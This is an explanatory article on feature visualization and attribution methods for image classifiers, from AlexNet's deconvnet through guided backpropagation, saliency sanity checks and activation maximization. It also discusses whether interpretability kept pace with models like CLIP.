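# Feature visualization from AlexNet to CLIP and whether interpretability kept up with larger vision models

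## What is feature visualization, and what grew between AlexNet and CLIP?

Feature visualization is a group of methods for finding out what individual neurons in an image-recognition network respond to. Researchers pick one neuron in a trained network and find or construct images that activate it strongly. From those images they try to work out what the neuron detects, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a dog's head. A related field, attribution, looks for the part of a particular image that drove the network's response.

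Researchers developed most feature visualization methods between 2013 and 2021, working with a few networks. AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, won the field's main image recognition contest in 2012. Google's InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, won it in 2014. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a family of models that learned to match images with their captions. It is only partly right to describe these networks as ever larger, as people usually do, and whether interpretability kept up depends a good deal on what "larger" means.

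### How a convolutional network works

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one grid of numbers into another. It does this with filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide across the grid. At every position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. A filter with positive weights on its left half and matching negative weights on its right detects vertical edges, because it gives about zero on a patch of even grey and a large number where a bright area on the left meets a dark one on the right.

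Each filter produces one such grid, called a channel. AlexNet's first layer, described by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has 96 filters and therefore 96 channels. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The next layer's filters slide over those channels instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of whatever the first layer detected.

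Before passing a sum on, the network replaces it with zero if it is negative. This step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With it, the activation of filter k at position (x, y) is

a_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(i, j, c) · h(x + i, y + j, c))

where h is the layer's input, w_k are the filter's weights and b_k is a constant that the network learns along with them. The sum runs over the positions (i, j) under the filter and over all input channels c. Some such bend in the function is necessary, because a stack of purely linear layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose this particular one for speed: a small test network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times faster than the same network with the older tanh function.

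A pooling step follows some of the layers and shrinks each channel by summarizing small neighbourhoods. AlexNet keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 window and spaces the windows two steps apart. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, explain that pooling is useful because it makes the network less sensitive to small shifts in position and lets later layers cover more of the picture. The region of the image that can affect a given activation is its receptive field. This field widens with depth, from an area that can hold an edge to one that can hold a whole animal.

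AlexNet ends with three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The last layer gives a score for each of 1,000 categories, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training starts from random weights. The network processes labelled photographs in batches of 128, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to make the correct labels more probable. The photographs came from ImageNet, a hand-labelled collection, and the contest used about 1.2 million of them for training.

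Nobody specifies what a filter in the middle of the network should detect. Training images are labeled "husky" or "school bus", and the filters become whatever helps the network get those labels right, so researchers have to work out afterward what the filters detect. Six years after AlexNet, Hadji and Wildes listed this among the field's open problems and noted that empirical work on it had mostly consisted of visualizations. By then, InceptionV1's features had at least been outlined. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced a longer article with the same title, describes them building up from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

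Krizhevsky and colleagues give AlexNet 650,000 neurons because they count a filter's output separately at every position. But a filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image, and work on feature visualization mostly treats the whole channel as one unit. From here on, "neuron" means a whole channel. By that count, AlexNet's first layer has 96 neurons and its five convolutional layers have 1,376 in total.

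### Dataset examples and optimized images

The simplest way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most strongly. These are called the neuron's dataset examples. They tend to be varied, and a researcher can also look at photographs that activate the neuron moderately or hardly at all.

The images that most strongly activate a neuron may not reveal what it detects, because some things often appear together in photographs. If nearly every snorkel in the collection appears against blue water, the top images for a snorkel neuron and a blue-water neuron may look much the same.

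The other way is to make an image from scratch. This uses the same calculus as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Starting from random noise, the computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Each step replaces the image x with x + η · ∂a/∂x, where a is the activation and η is a small step size. To visualize a channel, we take a to be the channel's activation over all positions together, and to visualize a single position, we use only the activation there.

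*Feature Visualization*, published in the online journal Distill in 2017, argues that optimization separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, if water does not help activate a snorkel neuron, there is no reason for it to appear in the neuron's optimized image. Optimization is also more flexible because it can target two neurons at once to show how they combine, whereas a fixed collection of photographs would show this only by chance.

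Optimization typically yields one extreme image per neuron, which may show only part of what the neuron responds to. A more serious problem is that, without constraints, optimization tends to produce a high-frequency pattern that activates the neuron very strongly but looks like static to a person. Much of the technical work on feature visualization has gone into constraints that keep the image away from such patterns.

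A case from *Feature Visualization* shows why researchers like to have both optimized images and dataset examples. The optimized image for one neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 shows eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the neuron detects the top of a dog's head. But when more images were optimized to differ from one another, some had no eyes, so fur was the better guess. The dataset examples broadly fit that guess, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

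### What grew, and what did not

The table compares the networks. Top-1 accuracy is the share of ImageNet test images for which the network's top-ranked category is correct. Figures marked "about" are rounded from commonly quoted values. A parameter is one adjustable number, such as a filter weight. CLIP's parameter counts cover only the half of the model that processes images.

| Network | Year | Depth | Parameters | Training images | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
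|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 layers | 60 million | 1.2 million, labelled | 62.5% |
| InceptionV1 | 2014 | 22 layers | 6.8 million | 1.2 million, labelled | about 70% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 50 layers | about 26 million | the same ImageNet set | about 76% |
| CLIP RN50x4 | 2021 | about 80 layers | about 87 million | 400 million, with captions | about 66%, without ImageNet training |
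| CLIP RN50x64 | 2021 | about 200 layers | about 420 million | 400 million, with captions | about 74%, without ImageNet training |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2021 | 24 blocks | about 300 million | 400 million, with captions | about 76%, without ImageNet training |
| DINOv3 (largest) | 2025 | 40 blocks | about 7 billion | about 1.7 billion, unlabelled | about 88%, with a classifier added |

ResNet-50 is a Microsoft network whose layers add their output to their input, which makes very deep networks trainable. The CLIP models with "RN" in their names are enlarged versions of it. ViT-L/14 and Meta's DINOv3 are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process them in blocks. Each block contains several layers, so their depths are not directly comparable with those above.

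The step from AlexNet to InceptionV1 is unusual because the later network is almost three times as deep and clearly more accurate, but has far fewer parameters. With a single crop of each test image, one copy of InceptionV1 missed the right answer in its top five guesses 10.07% of the time. AlexNet's figure was 17.0%, on an earlier edition of the test and with ten crops per image. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) claim in *Going deeper with convolutions* that their network has twelve times fewer parameters than AlexNet, but their layer-by-layer table adds up to about 6.8 million, which makes the ratio closer to nine.

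The saving in parameters comes mostly from the end of the network. Most of AlexNet's parameters are in its first fully connected layer, which connects every output of the last convolutional layer to 4,096 units. Szegedy and colleagues instead averaged each of their final 1,024 channels to one number and passed these numbers to a single layer that computes category scores. They also placed 1-by-1 filters before the larger filters inside the network, so that the larger ones process fewer channels.

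Parameter count was generally a poor guide to accuracy at the time. The team that came second in the 2014 contest built VGG-19, which has 138 million parameters according to the survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018). That is about twenty times as many as InceptionV1 has, but the team's entry scored slightly worse.

InceptionV1 has a ninth of AlexNet's parameters, but inspecting every neuron in it takes four times as much work, because that work depends more on the number of channels than on the parameters in a fully connected layer. The outputs of InceptionV1's two opening convolutions and nine Inception modules (the repeating blocks that give the design its name) total 5,744 channels, compared with 1,376 in AlexNet.

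The image half of CLIP RN50x4, the version that interpretability researchers have studied most closely, has only about one and a half times as many parameters as AlexNet. But CLIP trained on more than 300 times as many images, 400 million compared with AlexNet's 1.2 million. Those images came with captions instead of category labels, and a caption can mention things outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as a person, a mood or a brand. CLIP's accuracy figures also measure a harder task, since the model picks the best-fitting category name without having trained on the ImageNet labels.

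Training compute grew along with the datasets, although the early reports are too imprecise for an exact ratio. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two GPUs. Szegedy and colleagues trained their network on CPUs and roughly estimated that a few high-end GPUs could train it within a week. OpenAI trained the largest CLIP network in the table for 18 days on 592 GPUs, which is about a thousand times AlexNet's GPU-days, and the GPUs were much faster.

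### A prediction from 2019

Chris Olah expected something less simple than networks becoming harder to understand as they improved, which is what most people would guess. He then led an interpretability team at OpenAI and had worked on feature visualization at Google. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes his position based on long conversations with him, and Olah replied underneath that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". The question matters for AI safety because tools for inspecting networks are of little use if they stop working on the powerful ones.

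The prediction is a graph of interpretability against model strength. The curve starts high with simple models such as linear regression, whose coefficients anyone can read off. As models get stronger, it drops into a valley of confused abstractions, then climbs to a peak of crisp abstractions at around human-level performance. Beyond that, it falls again as the abstractions become increasingly alien.

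Hubinger argued that models in the valley lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires, so they use muddled substitutes. A stronger model can express the proper concepts, which people recognize because they divide up the visual world in much the same way. A model that goes well beyond human ability may find concepts that are just as crisp but that no person has. In the comments, Olah softened this last claim somewhat. He expected such abstractions to take more and more effort to understand, and he pointed out that existing vision models already contained some that people lack, such as distinctions between dog breeds, about which he had learned a great deal.

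The post's only evidence is that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, which is thin support for a curve with three bends. Both networks trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, so the comparison cannot show what more data does. InceptionV1 has fewer parameters than AlexNet, so the comparison cannot show that adding parameters helps. Depth, accuracy and the number of channels all increased at once. InceptionV1 counts as the stronger model only if "model strength" on the graph means something like accuracy.

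A December 2022 post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, tried to apply the graph to language models. Olah replied that people should not take it too seriously, because he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition. He still believed in some kind of trend, based on observations he called qualitative and unsystematic. In his account, a network trained on handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layers and very hard with one. Large convolutional networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

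The explanations he offered for the trend may be more useful than the graph, because they imply different results for CLIP. The original explanation is that neurons become clearer as models become more capable, until the models pass human level. Another is overfitting, where a network memorizes peculiarities of its training images instead of learning general patterns. In that case, the amount and difficulty of the data would matter most, and CLIP's 400 million captioned images should help a great deal. A third is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Clarity would then depend on the number of neurons relative to features, and InceptionV1 could have clearer neurons than AlexNet because it has four times as many channels, even if its concepts are no better.

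Olah also allowed that the pattern might hold only for vision models, or only for the ones he had studied. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, offers some evidence for this in an exchange reproduced in the 2022 post. He found one-layer language models easier to interpret than large ones, the reverse of what Olah saw in vision models. Researchers later tested the prediction for vision models in controlled experiments with human participants.

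### Four tests of keeping up

Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, accepted that better image classifiers seem to use concepts closer to human ones and doubted that this settled much. Without knowing how a network builds a "concept", he argued, it is hard to reason about it with confidence. Optimized images can turn bizarre when the search is free enough, which suggested to him that researchers did not really know what the neurons represent. And work that goes through neurons and weights by hand was not something he expected to scale. These are separate complaints, and a method can escape one of them and still fall to another. So it helps to split "keeping up" into four tests:

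- The method runs on the larger network, in the sense that the procedure finishes and produces an image that activates the chosen neuron.
- Its output is readable, so that a person can look at the image and say what it shows.
- Its output is true of the neuron, so that what the person says predicts which new images will activate the neuron and which will not.
- The human labour per network stays affordable.

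If optimization produces static that strongly activates a neuron, the method has run but the result is unreadable. It is harder to notice when a readable image is misleading. Optimized images can look almost photographic if they are forced to resemble real pictures, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may then be unclear what came from the network and what came from the constraint. The dog's head that turned out to be fur was also readable. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a clear picture of one of them shows at most part of what the neuron detects. Olah's ranking of AlexNet below InceptionV1 is an expert's judgment of how readable the images are, and it doesn't settle whether they accurately show what the neurons detect.

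The two sides disagreed about labour less over the facts than over what to expect. Hubinger reports that Olah was optimistic about understanding a network if one is willing to put in a lot of energy, for instance by inspecting every neuron. Olah compared the likely result to human-readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about six working weeks for AlexNet's convolutional layers and about six months for InceptionV1. Either is feasible for a determined team. At the same rate, a network with a hundred thousand neurons would take one person about eight years, not including time to study the connections between neurons.

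## What did deconvolution show about AlexNet?

Printing the weights of AlexNet's first-layer filters as colours shows the pattern each filter matches. This stops working at the second layer, where the weights apply to the first layer's output channels instead of colours. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found a way to get pictures from the deeper layers and used those pictures to improve on AlexNet. They argued that without knowing how such networks work, people could only build better ones by trial and error.

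The deconvnet is a second network that attaches to the trained one and runs its steps in reverse. It projects a single activation back to pixels to show what in the photograph caused it. Zeiler had earlier used deconvnets to learn features from unlabelled images, but here the deconvnet is not trained and uses the filters of the network under study.

### From one activation back to pixels

The procedure has six steps:

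1. Run a photograph through the network. At every max-pooling step, record which position in each window held the largest value. These records are called switches.
2. In the layer under study, keep one activation and set all the others to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position stored in its switch, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify: apply a ReLU, so that the reconstructed activations are non-negative like the original ones.
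5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters in transposed form, which spreads each value back over the patch it came from.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until you reach the pixels.

Suppose a 2-by-2 pooling window holds 1 and 0 in its top row and 5 and 2 in its bottom row. Max-pooling passes on the 5, and the switch records "bottom left". If a value of 4 arrives at this window on the way back, unpooling writes 4 at the bottom left and zeros elsewhere. It cannot recover the original 1 and 2, so it only approximately reverses pooling.

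The 4 is positive, so rectification leaves it unchanged. Suppose the filter below is a 2×2 edge detector with weights 1 and −1 in each row. The deconvnet multiplies these weights by 4 and writes the results, 4 and −4 in each row, onto the patch. Where neighbouring patches overlap, it adds their values. The result is bright on the left and dark on the right, which is the edge the filter detects.

### Edges, textures, parts and objects

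Zeiler and Fergus applied deconvolution to their improved version of AlexNet, which had the same eight layers and was trained on the same ImageNet photographs. For layers 2 to 5, they picked neurons at random and found each one's nine strongest activations in the validation set, 50,000 photographs kept out of training. They projected each activation back separately and printed the result beside the matching patch of the photograph.

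Neurons in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 was more category-specific, with neurons for dog faces and birds' legs. Neurons in layer 5 responded to whole objects in a variety of poses, including keyboards and dogs.

Some projections seemed to reveal more than the photographs did. The nine photo patches for one neuron in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but their projections showed the grass in the background rather than the objects in front.

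The same pictures, made at intervals during training, suggested that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training set, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50.

### Covering up parts of the image

A classifier could label a photograph correctly from the object's surroundings alone. To check for this, Zeiler and Fergus ran the network on copies of a photograph, each with a grey square covering a different part. For each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct label, the label the network ranked first, and the total activation of the layer 5 neuron that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

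In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when a square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". So the network was using the dog to predict "Pomeranian", at least in this photograph.

The other two photographs show that a neuron can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the classification, which makes it harder to explain a decision by looking at one neuron. In a picture of a car, the most active neuron responded to lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In a picture of several people and a dog, the most active neuron responded to the faces, but the classification depended on the dog.

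Zeiler and Fergus also used the experiment to check the deconvnet. When the square covered the region shown in a neuron's projection, the neuron's activation fell, and they took this as validating their other projections. The drop means that something in the region matters to the neuron, but it doesn't confirm that the neuron responds to the particular lines the deconvnet drew.

A related experiment used five photographs of dogs facing the camera. Zeiler and Fergus masked the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye, and measured whether a layer's activations shifted in the same directions for all five dogs, with a lower score meaning more agreement. In layer 5 the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the eyes and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. This suggests that layer 5 treats one dog's eye somewhat like another's, although nobody had trained it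 to match parts. In layer 7 the scores for facial features and random regions were almost the same.

### Repairing AlexNet's first two layers

Zeiler and Fergus found two faults in the original AlexNet design. The first-layer filters matched very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing artifacts, which are false patterns that appear when a system samples fine detail too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed these artifacts to the first layer's stride, the distance a filter moves between positions, which is four pixels in AlexNet.

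They reduced these filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and cut the stride from 4 to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the artifacts disappeared from the second layer. The network also became more accurate. These are error rates for single networks on the 2012 validation set:

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as Krizhevsky and colleagues reported it | 40.7% | 18.2% |
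| AlexNet, as Zeiler and Fergus retrained it | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Repaired network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Repaired network with more channels in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The repair removed about one in eleven top-5 errors. Zeiler and Fergus combined six networks to reduce the test-set error to 14.8%, the best published result until that year's contest. Researchers rarely improve a leading model by looking inside it, finding a fault and fixing it.

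It is less clear how much of the gain came from the new filter size and stride. Zeiler and Fergus also added connections in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet had left out because it was split across two GPUs, and they capped the size of the filter weights after noticing that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest. None of their published comparisons changes only the filter size and stride.

Each first-layer filter in the repaired network has 147 weights, compared with 363 in AlexNet, but the network applies it at about four times as many positions because the stride is half as long. Adding parameters by doubling the width of the two large fully connected layers raised the repaired network's top-5 error from 16.5% to 17.0%.

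The diagnosis depended only partly on the deconvnet. The gap between fine and coarse patterns is visible in the printed first-layer filters, without any projection. Seeing the aliasing in the second layer did require the deconvnet, but the projection itself may have produced some of that pattern, since copies of an 11-pixel filter placed four pixels apart overlap unevenly. The lower error rate doesn't depend on how faithful the pictures were, because the change they suggested could be tested without them.

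### Springenberg's network without max-pooling

The deconvnet needs a photograph to produce a picture, because the switches come from that photograph. Each picture shows something about one neuron's response to one photograph, and a different photograph that activates the same neuron could give quite a different picture. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Striving for Simplicity* that the pictures therefore do not directly show what a neuron has learned.

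Springenberg and colleagues built a network without max-pooling, which instead shrinks each channel by using filters with a stride of 2. It had 12 convolutional layers and fewer than 10 million parameters, about a sixth of AlexNet's, and its top-1 error was 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%. Without switches, the deconvnet produced usable pictures of the first three layers but no sharp, recognizable structure in the higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues argued that a higher neuron responds to many different images, so no single picture can represent them all, and a photograph is needed to pick one out.

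The deconvnet first had problems on a network that was deeper than AlexNet but had far fewer parameters and was about as accurate. The problems came from a change in design, the move away from max pooling, which later networks continued. ResNet-50 has a single max-pooling layer, and the CLIP networks based on it use average pooling instead.

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed as a replacement for the deconvnet, differs from it only in how it passes values back through a ReLU. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) had already shown that the deconvnet is almost the same as computing the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the image, and that the two differ at the ReLU. For example, three neurons in a lower layer might have values of 3, −1 and 2 before the ReLU on the forward pass, and receive the values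 −2, 5 and 4 on the backward pass.

| Method | What it passes down | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the arriving value, if the neuron was active | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Deconvnet | the arriving value, if it is positive | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | the arriving value, if both hold | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Neuron 1 was active and lowered the activation of the neuron under study. The gradient keeps this information, but the other two methods discard it, so their pictures don't show what lowered the activation. Neuron 2 was switched off and contributed nothing, but the deconvnet still passes its value down. Max-pooling usually hides this mistake because a switched-off neuron is rarely the largest in its window, so unpooling gives it a zero.

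Guided backpropagation avoids the mistake with or without pooling, and it produced clean pictures from the highest layers of the new network. Springenberg and colleagues had to add max-pooling to that network after training to compare the methods, and this change could have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage. So they repeated the comparison on a close copy of AlexNet trained with max-pooling, and guided backpropagation still produced cleaner pictures.

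### Do the pictures depend on the neuron?

If a picture shows what one neuron detects, choosing another neuron should change it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested this on AlexNet. They ran a photograph forward once and stored the switches and the record of which neurons were active. Then they started the backward pass from the most active neuron, from another neuron picked at random, and from a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially in the deepest layers, whether they used the deconvnet, the gradient or guided backpropagation. They concluded that the picture depends mostly on the stored information and very little on the choice of neuron.

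Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why the pictures look so good anyway. They started with a network that had learned nothing: one convolutional layer with random filters, a ReLU, and a layer of class scores with random weights. Write y for a patch of the image, w_i for the filters and v_i for the weight that connects filter i at this patch to the class score. The contribution of the patch to the guided backpropagation picture is proportional to

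Σ_i max(0, v_i) · [w_i · y > 0] · w_i

where the bracket is 1 if the filter is active on the patch and 0 if it is not. A random filter can point in any direction, but the active ones all point at least slightly towards y. When the method adds up many of them, their other components cancel and what remains points along y. The output is approximately the patch itself, and putting the patches together gives back the photograph. The class score hardly matters, because the weights v_i are never negative after rectification and only change the size of each term.

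The plain gradient includes both positive and negative v_i, so the terms cancel and leave noise. The deconvnet also produces noise on this simple network, because it lacks the bracket and sums active and inactive filters alike. With max-pooling, the switches have roughly the same effect as the bracket, and the deconvnet starts to recover the image too, though with some texture-like artifacts.

Nie and colleagues confirmed each of these predictions on a random network with 256 filters. They also tested VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet network. With random weights, both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation reproduced fine details of a cat photo. After training, the two methods recovered only parts of the photo, because trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges.

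Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, switching between randomly chosen classes changed the gradient picture much more than it changed the other two. This result conflicts with Mahendran and Vedaldi's view of the gradient and is more convincing because it comes from a larger sample. The two groups agree about the deconvnet. But most of Nie and colleagues' evidence concerns pictures of class scores, and they did not test individual middle-layer neurons, which were Zeiler and Fergus's main subject.

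Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the idea into a general test. They took Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, and replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A picture that reflects what the network has learned should change as the learned weights disappear. The gradient passed, as did GradCAM, a method that marks the image regions important for a class. Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures didn't change however many layers they randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the outputs of guided backpropagation and GradCAM, also failed. The failing pictures closely resembled the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network.

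In a second test, they trained small networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize. The guided backpropagation pictures changed this time, but they still marked most of the digit, and a person could easily have mistaken them for real explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet, though people sometimes cite these results against it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested it in *When Explanations Lie* (2019), using 200 validation photographs on each of several networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The deconvnet also failed, because its pictures did not depend on the weights of the later layers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same test to a vision transformer.

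### Which findings survive

The progression from edges to whole objects still holds, because the evidence for it doesn't rest on the deconvnet projections alone. Zeiler and Fergus chose photographs that strongly activated each neuron, and they printed the original patches beside the projections. Mahendran and Vedaldi also note that the photograph already represents the neuron before the deconvnet is applied. Nine patches of dog faces are good evidence that a neuron responds to something about dog faces. Google's later work on InceptionV1 found a similar progression using other methods.

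Claims about which part of a patch matters are weaker, especially in the deeper layers. For example, the projections for the grass neuron showed grass, but a method that mostly redraws the photograph's edges could draw grass even if the neuron didn't respond to it. A better test would be to cover the grass with a grey square and measure the neuron's activation.

The occlusion experiment only changes the input and records how the network responds, so it doesn't need the deconvnet. It has become a standard technique, and Batra, who teaches computer vision at Georgia Tech, includes it in his lectures and credits Zeiler and Fergus. But it requires a separate run for every position of the square and applies to only one photograph at a time.

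The deconvnet did well on readability, one of the four tests of keeping up. But its pictures were sharp because they copied the photograph, so people had little reason to suspect that the pictures showed so little about the neuron. Mahendran and Vedaldi noted that images optimized from random noise avoid this problem, because there is no photograph to copy.

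## How were images optimized from noise made readable on deeper networks?

An image optimized from random noise can't be a copy of a photograph, but at first people couldn't make out much in such images. Between 2009 and 2017 researchers made them readable, first on small networks for handwritten digits, then on AlexNet, and finally on InceptionV1, which is deeper and more accurate than AlexNet but has fewer parameters. Every method they found steers the search towards certain kinds of image, so it can also add details that have little to do with the neuron.

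### The objective and the loop

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the basic method, activation maximization. It searches for the image that most activates a neuron among all images with the same norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a limit on the norm, the search would never finish, because doubling an image's contrast roughly doubles a first-layer neuron's response. With the limit, the best image for a first-layer neuron is the neuron's own filter, scaled to the allowed norm. The method therefore gives the same result as printing the weights in the first layer, which is the only layer where printing them works.

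Most later work replaces the fixed norm with a penalty. The search then looks for the image x that maximizes

a(x) − λ · R(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty that is larger for less desirable images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search itself is a loop called gradient ascent, which starts from random noise or a plain grey image and repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation. The penalty can enter each step through its own gradient, or the program can alter the image directly after the step, for instance by blurring it. The loop ends when the activation stops rising or after a set number of steps.

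Erhan and colleagues tried this on fully connected networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 by 12. For each neuron, they started from nine random images, most of which led to about the same pattern. Most patterns also activated the intended neuron more strongly than the rest of the layer.

Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to ImageNet in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their network resembled AlexNet but was narrower, with 64 first-layer filters instead of 96. They visualized output categories instead of neurons in the middle of the network, and penalized the image's squared norm. The results contained little beyond recognizable fragments, such as dog faces and fox ears.

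To make an image for an output category, the search can maximize either the category's score before the softmax or its probability after it. The probability can rise just because other categories' scores fall. If there are only two categories and both score 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the second category's score to −2 raises the first one's probability to 98%, even if the image shows nothing more of the first category. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the score for this reason, and the images they made from probabilities were worse. *Feature Visualization* confirms that scores give better images, but suggests that the reason may be that the softmax is harder to optimize through.

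### Why the search finds noise

On a network like AlexNet, optimizing an image without a penalty fills it with high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Nobody fully understands why, though there are several partial explanations.

One explanation for the noise is that layers that shrink the grid, through pooling or a stride above 1, send the gradient back unevenly, so some pixels receive larger values than their neighbours. According to *Feature Visualization*, this gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, which optimization adds to the image at every step. AlexNet has four such layers and InceptionV1 has five, so if this is right, InceptionV1's extra depth should not make the noise much worse.

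In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues found another possible cause in the first layer. On real photographs, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest edges averaged 5.4, about 17 times less. For both groups to influence a second-layer neuron equally, its weights for the fine filters must be about 17 times as large. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those same weights, so the gradient would favour fine detail by the same factor. They offered this as a tentative hypothesis because it assumes that the second-layer weights compensate in this way.

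The number of pixels also matters. AlexNet's input consists of about 155,000 numbers. Networks respond almost linearly to small changes, so tiny shifts in every number, each in the right direction, add up to a large change in activation. This also helps explain adversarial examples, which are photographs that a network misclassifies after changes too small for people to notice.

### High confidence in unrecognizable images

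Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had hoped that maximizing a network's confidence in a category would produce recognizable pictures of it. They used a close copy of AlexNet and, in most experiments, a method that needs no gradient. A program altered images at random and kept a new version whenever the network was more confident in some category than it had been for any earlier image.

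When the program altered pixels independently, the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was only 21.59%, but for 45 categories the network was at least 99% confident in such an image. In another version, a small second network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetric and repeating patterns. These images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, compared with 86.7% for real photographs that the network classified correctly. Gradient ascent reached 99.99%, also with mostly unrecognizable images.

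A small network trained on handwritten digits was easier to fool, and classified static as digits with 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 rounds. This may mean that more training data or more categories make a network harder to fool, but the two networks also differ in size and in the kind of images they process.

Greater depth and accuracy did not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images for 231 categories that received an average confidence of at least 90% from InceptionV1 and two versions of AlexNet. Since no confidence can exceed 100%, that average requires at least 70% from each network, including InceptionV1.

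Their explanation is that a classifier only learns to separate categories, so the region of image space it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish. A search can go deep into this region without coming near a photograph. Some images still had features of the labeled object. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. People could often see why the network had chosen a label once they knew the label.

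### Feature inversion and total variation

Feature inversion uses the same kind of loop to find out what a layer has kept from a photograph. Instead of raising one neuron's activation, it looks for an image that reproduces all of the layer's activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, minimized

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λ · R(x)

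where Φ gives the layer's activations, x₀ is the photograph and x starts as random noise. The deconvnet needs switches from the layers below, but this method uses only the activations of the layer itself.

The penalty has two parts. The first grows with the sixth power of each pixel's distance from the average, so doubling the distance multiplies this part by 64. This keeps pixels within a normal range and barely affects those close to the average. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

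Total variation can distinguish static from smoother patterns that have the same norm. Take one row of eight pixels that alternate between 1 and −1, and another with four 1s followed by four −1s. The squares add up to 8 in both rows, so they have the same norm. But if we square the differences between neighbours and add them up, we get 28 for the alternating row, which has seven jumps of 2, and 4 for the other row, which has one.

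A gradual ramp from 1 to −1 over the same eight pixels adds only about 0.6 to the penalty, so squaring the differences between neighboring pixels favors soft transitions over sharp edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed that this made their images look washed out. Adding up the differences without squaring them penalizes a ramp and an edge equally, but isolated spikes then appeared in the images.

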